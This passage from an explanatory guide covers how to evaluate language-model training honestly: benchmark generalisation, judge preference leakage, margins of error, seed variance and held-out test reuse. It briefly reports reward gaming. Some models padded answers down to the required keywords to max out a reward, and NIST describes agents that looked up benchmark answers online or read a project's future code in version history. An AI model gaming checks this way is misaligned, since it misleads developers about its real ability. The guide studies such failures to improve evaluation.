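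Chanda and colleagues provide an example of why this matters. They fine-tuned models on examples that an existing method, LESS, had selected for their similarity to each benchmark, and on random examples from the same pool. With 25,000 examples, these were the average scores over six benchmarks and three training runs:

| Model | Random examples | Examples selected for each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
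| Qwen2-7B | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.5 | 45.0 |

Targeting helped one model a great deal, made little difference to another and apparently hurt the third. Chanda and colleagues' method, which chose a varied mixture without using the benchmarks, beat LESS in all 36 comparisons. They had an interest in their method doing well, but the result suggests that a developer shouldn't assume targeted data will beat a good general mixture.

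### New criteria for the same aim

Testing a model on new prompts can't show whether it has learned only the criteria in its rubric. Instruction following is a clear test of this, because a program can check many instructions without a judge. IFEval has 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words. Many developers have trained on these types, so *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which uses 58 others. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires twice as many statements as questions.

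They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with reinforcement learning on IFEval's instruction types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, so the model had learned something that applied to unfamiliar instructions. It still failed more than half of IFBench, but overfitting doesn't explain the whole gap between the two scores, because some of IFBench's instructions are harder, such as one that requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

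The same training made the answers worse in another way. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the extra instructions from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 score how well each answer dealt with what remained. The model from before the training scored higher. The win rate on AlpacaEval's general requests also fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Adding a reward model to the training raised it to 31.6%, but then IFBench reached only 30. A developer using only IFEval and IFBench would have chosen the version that was worse at answering people's questions.

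Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, repeated this kind of comparison with two training sets. IFTrain, from Pyatkin and colleagues, rewards only instructions that a program can check. LIFT-Train, their own set, asks for documents with a given outline and also rewards the required content. The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-7B gained or lost:

| Test | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
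|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

LIFT-Bench comes from the same generator as LIFT-Train, and the same model judges both. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are the only tests in the table that resemble neither training set. Only Goldstein and colleagues' own data improved the scores on those two, as they point out, but changes of a point or less on tests with 1,000 to 2,000 prompts are probably too small to distinguish from chance. The more striking result is that a gain of 40 points on one test of instruction following came with a gain of about one point on four others.

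Current models score much higher. LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, lists an average of 84.4% on IFEval across 64 models and a top score of 95.0%. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%.

Models rank differently on IFBench than on general ability. Ai2 (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index, yet the leading Claude models scored only 54.3% to 58.6% on IFBench. Some developers may have trained their models more on this kind of instruction. IFBench's instruction types have been public since 2025, so they may no longer be new to the latest models, and a high score is now weaker evidence of generalisation.

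### A different judge

A judge may favour a model because the judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. The judge may be that same model, may have learned from that model or may belong to the same family. *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 paper by Dawei Li and colleagues, named this problem. In the paper's experiments, judges tended to favour small models trained on the judges' own answers.

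Searching for copied questions doesn't detect preference leakage. In the work of Zou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the example solutions for training and later graded answers on VitaBench, a test of tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. The reported 11.3% gain on VitaBench may therefore partly reflect preference leakage. The 14.2% gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is less exposed to this problem because programs check the results.

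Training two student models on different teachers' answers and having both teachers judge them can show how much the teachers favour their own students. Suppose teacher A picks its own student's answer in 58% of comparisons, while teacher B picks the answer from A's student in 46%. If both teachers are equally biased towards their own students, the unbiased figure is 52% and each teacher's bias is 6 points. Comparing the 52% with the result from an unrelated third judge can test the assumption of equal bias.

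### People and transcripts

The people in step 7 should see the user's question and both answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. Several opinions on each pair are more useful than one, because people will often disagree. When Ai2 collected four human judgements for each pair of answers from 16 models, people agreed with one another only 67% of the time.

Reader preference can also be the wrong standard. Readers may prefer a confident answer about a herbal remedy to an accurate one, so the panel for that question should include doctors who have read the trial.

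Reading transcripts can show why a score moved, and some failures are obvious without a statistical test. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some high-scoring answers contained little besides the required words. Pyatkin and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices and the model repeats "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold type.

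For agents, the transcript should include every action, because a final answer could look sound even if the model did not solve the task as intended. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that looked up benchmark answers online, and others that found information about a project's future code in its version history.

A random sample is enough to find common faults. If a fault appears in 5% of answers, reading 60 gives a 95% chance of seeing it. If it appears in 1%, the developer needs to read about 300 for the same chance. It also helps to read the highest-scoring answers and those the judge and human readers disagree on.

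### How small a gain a test can detect

Each test is a sample of the prompts a developer could have written, and another sample would give a different score. For a pass rate p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a difference between two independent runs with similar pass rates, the margin is √2 times as large. At a pass rate of 50%, this gives:

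| Items | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 19 points | 27 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points |

ANIMA has only 26 questions, which limits the precision of a score even if each question is asked many times. Suppose a model passes half the questions 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Asking each question five times instead of once reduces the margin of error for one score from 19 points to about 13, but no number of attempts gets it below 11.5.

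Counting criteria instead of prompts makes a test look larger than it is. If 50 prompts have ten criteria each, and the verdicts within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 verdicts give about as much information as 135 independent ones. The margin of error is then 8.4 points instead of 4.4.

A paired comparison is more precise. Both models answer the same prompts, and the developer looks at the difference on each prompt, so hard prompts no longer add noise by chance. If b is the share of prompts that only the new model passes and c is the share that only the comparison model passes, the margin is

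1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose two models are tested on the same 500 prompts. Only the new model passes on 13% of them, and only the comparison model passes on 7%. The gain is 6 points with a margin of error of 3.9, so chance in the choice of prompts is an unlikely explanation. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of 500 prompts, the margin would have been 6.2 points, and the gain could plausibly have been due to chance.

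Pairing doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. Ai2 trained the 70B Tülu 3 model three times on the same fine-tuning data, changing only the random seed, and got average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Five runs of the 8B model all scored between 59.8 and 60.1, so the amount of variation is hard to predict. Ai2 kept the best run at each size, which is sensible for a product but slightly overstates how well the method typically performs.

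The standard deviation of the three larger runs is about 1.3 points. If the models in the paired example vary as much, the margin for the difference between the two datasets rises from 3.9 to about 5.4 points with one training run per dataset, or to about 4.4 with three. These figures are rough because three runs are too few to measure the variation well. Still, a larger test can't replace repeated training, since even a million prompts would leave a margin of about 3.7 points with one run per dataset.

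### A worked case

Suppose a developer trains a medical assistant to say when the evidence is weak. The comparison model has learned from the same number of ordinary medical answers by the same teacher. Each test has 500 prompts, and the developer has trained both models three times. These are the gains over the comparison model:

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, training rubric | +20 points | The training changed what the rubric measures |
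| New prompts, same rubric | +15 points | About 5 points came from familiar prompts |
| New prompts, new criteria for the same aim | +6 points | About 9 points depended on the original criteria |
| People without a rubric | 48% prefer the new model | No overall improvement that readers notice |

The drop in the gain from 20 points to 15 on the new prompts is normal. If the gain had fallen to 3, the developer would have needed more varied training prompts. When an unrelated judge scores the new prompts using the old rubric, the new model still gains 14 points, so the training judge's biases explain little of the improvement.

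The drop from 15 to 6 is more serious. Under the old rubric, answers earned points for stating that a trial was small. The new criteria test whether the advice is as cautious as the evidence requires, and whether the model still gives a firm answer when the evidence is strong. The model has apparently learned to mention a trial's size more reliably than it has learned to change its advice. The 6-point gain is still probably real, given the margin of about 4.4, and it best measures progress towards the aim.

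With one vote on each of 500 pairs, the 48% has a margin of error of 4.4 points. This result doesn't show that the answers got worse, but it makes a clear overall improvement unlikely. The developer should keep the comparison model deployed for now and read the pairs in which people preferred it.

If the new answers are padded, the rubric needs a penalty for padding. If they hedge about well-tested treatments, the training data need more examples where a firm answer is right. If readers just disliked hearing that a remedy might not work, doctors who have the evidence in front of them should judge the answers, and the 6 points might justify a release. More training on the same rubric would be a mistake in all three cases, because the rubric score is the only result that already looks good.

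### Using up a held-out test

Once the developer revises the data in response to these results, the tests are no longer fully held out.

Part of the damage comes from choosing the highest score when chance affects the scores, as on Chatbot Arena. If the developer tries 20 equally good datasets and keeps the one that scores highest on 500 prompts, that dataset will look about 2.6 points better than it is, given the paired margin from the earlier example.

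Using each result to design the next attempt can do more harm. In an extreme example, 100 answer sheets for a test of 500 yes-or-no questions are filled in by tossing coins. The best sheet will score about 56%. Reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then letting all 100 sheets vote on each question, produces a combined sheet that will score about 64%, although it contains no knowledge and would score 50% on new questions. The gain comes entirely from what the scores revealed about the correct answers.

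The theory of adaptive data analysis studies how far such reuse can mislead. One argument counts the models that a developer could end up testing. If there are m possibilities, then with 95% probability every one of their scores on n items is within

√(ln(2m / 0.05) / (2n))

of its true value. For one model and 500 items, this guarantees a margin of 6.1 points, which is wider than the earlier 4.4 because it makes fewer assumptions. Suppose the developer tests five models in turn and learns only whether each one passed. The results can lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different models, and the guaranteed margin is 8.4 points. If the developer sees exact scores, each test has 501 possible results, the number of possible models exceeds 60 billion, and the margin grows to 16.9 points. Revealing less after each test therefore makes it last longer.

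Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). A program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. If they differ, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. The developer then learns little about the held-out items except when the model has overfitted. In theory, developers can run many more tests chosen in light of earlier results than they could if they saw exact scores, but the guarantees are of little practical use with a few hundred prompts.

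The theory also assumes that the held-out items represent the intended use, so it does not protect against gaps in the rubric or a judge that rewards padding.

Reusing a test may do less harm in practice than the worst case suggests. In 2019, after researchers had spent years choosing methods by their scores on the ImageNet test, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new version of it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and Recht's team attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images. This is reassuring about using a test to choose methods, but the earlier researchers mostly worked with a fixed set of training images. A developer who writes new examples after every failed criterion has far more freedom to fit the test.
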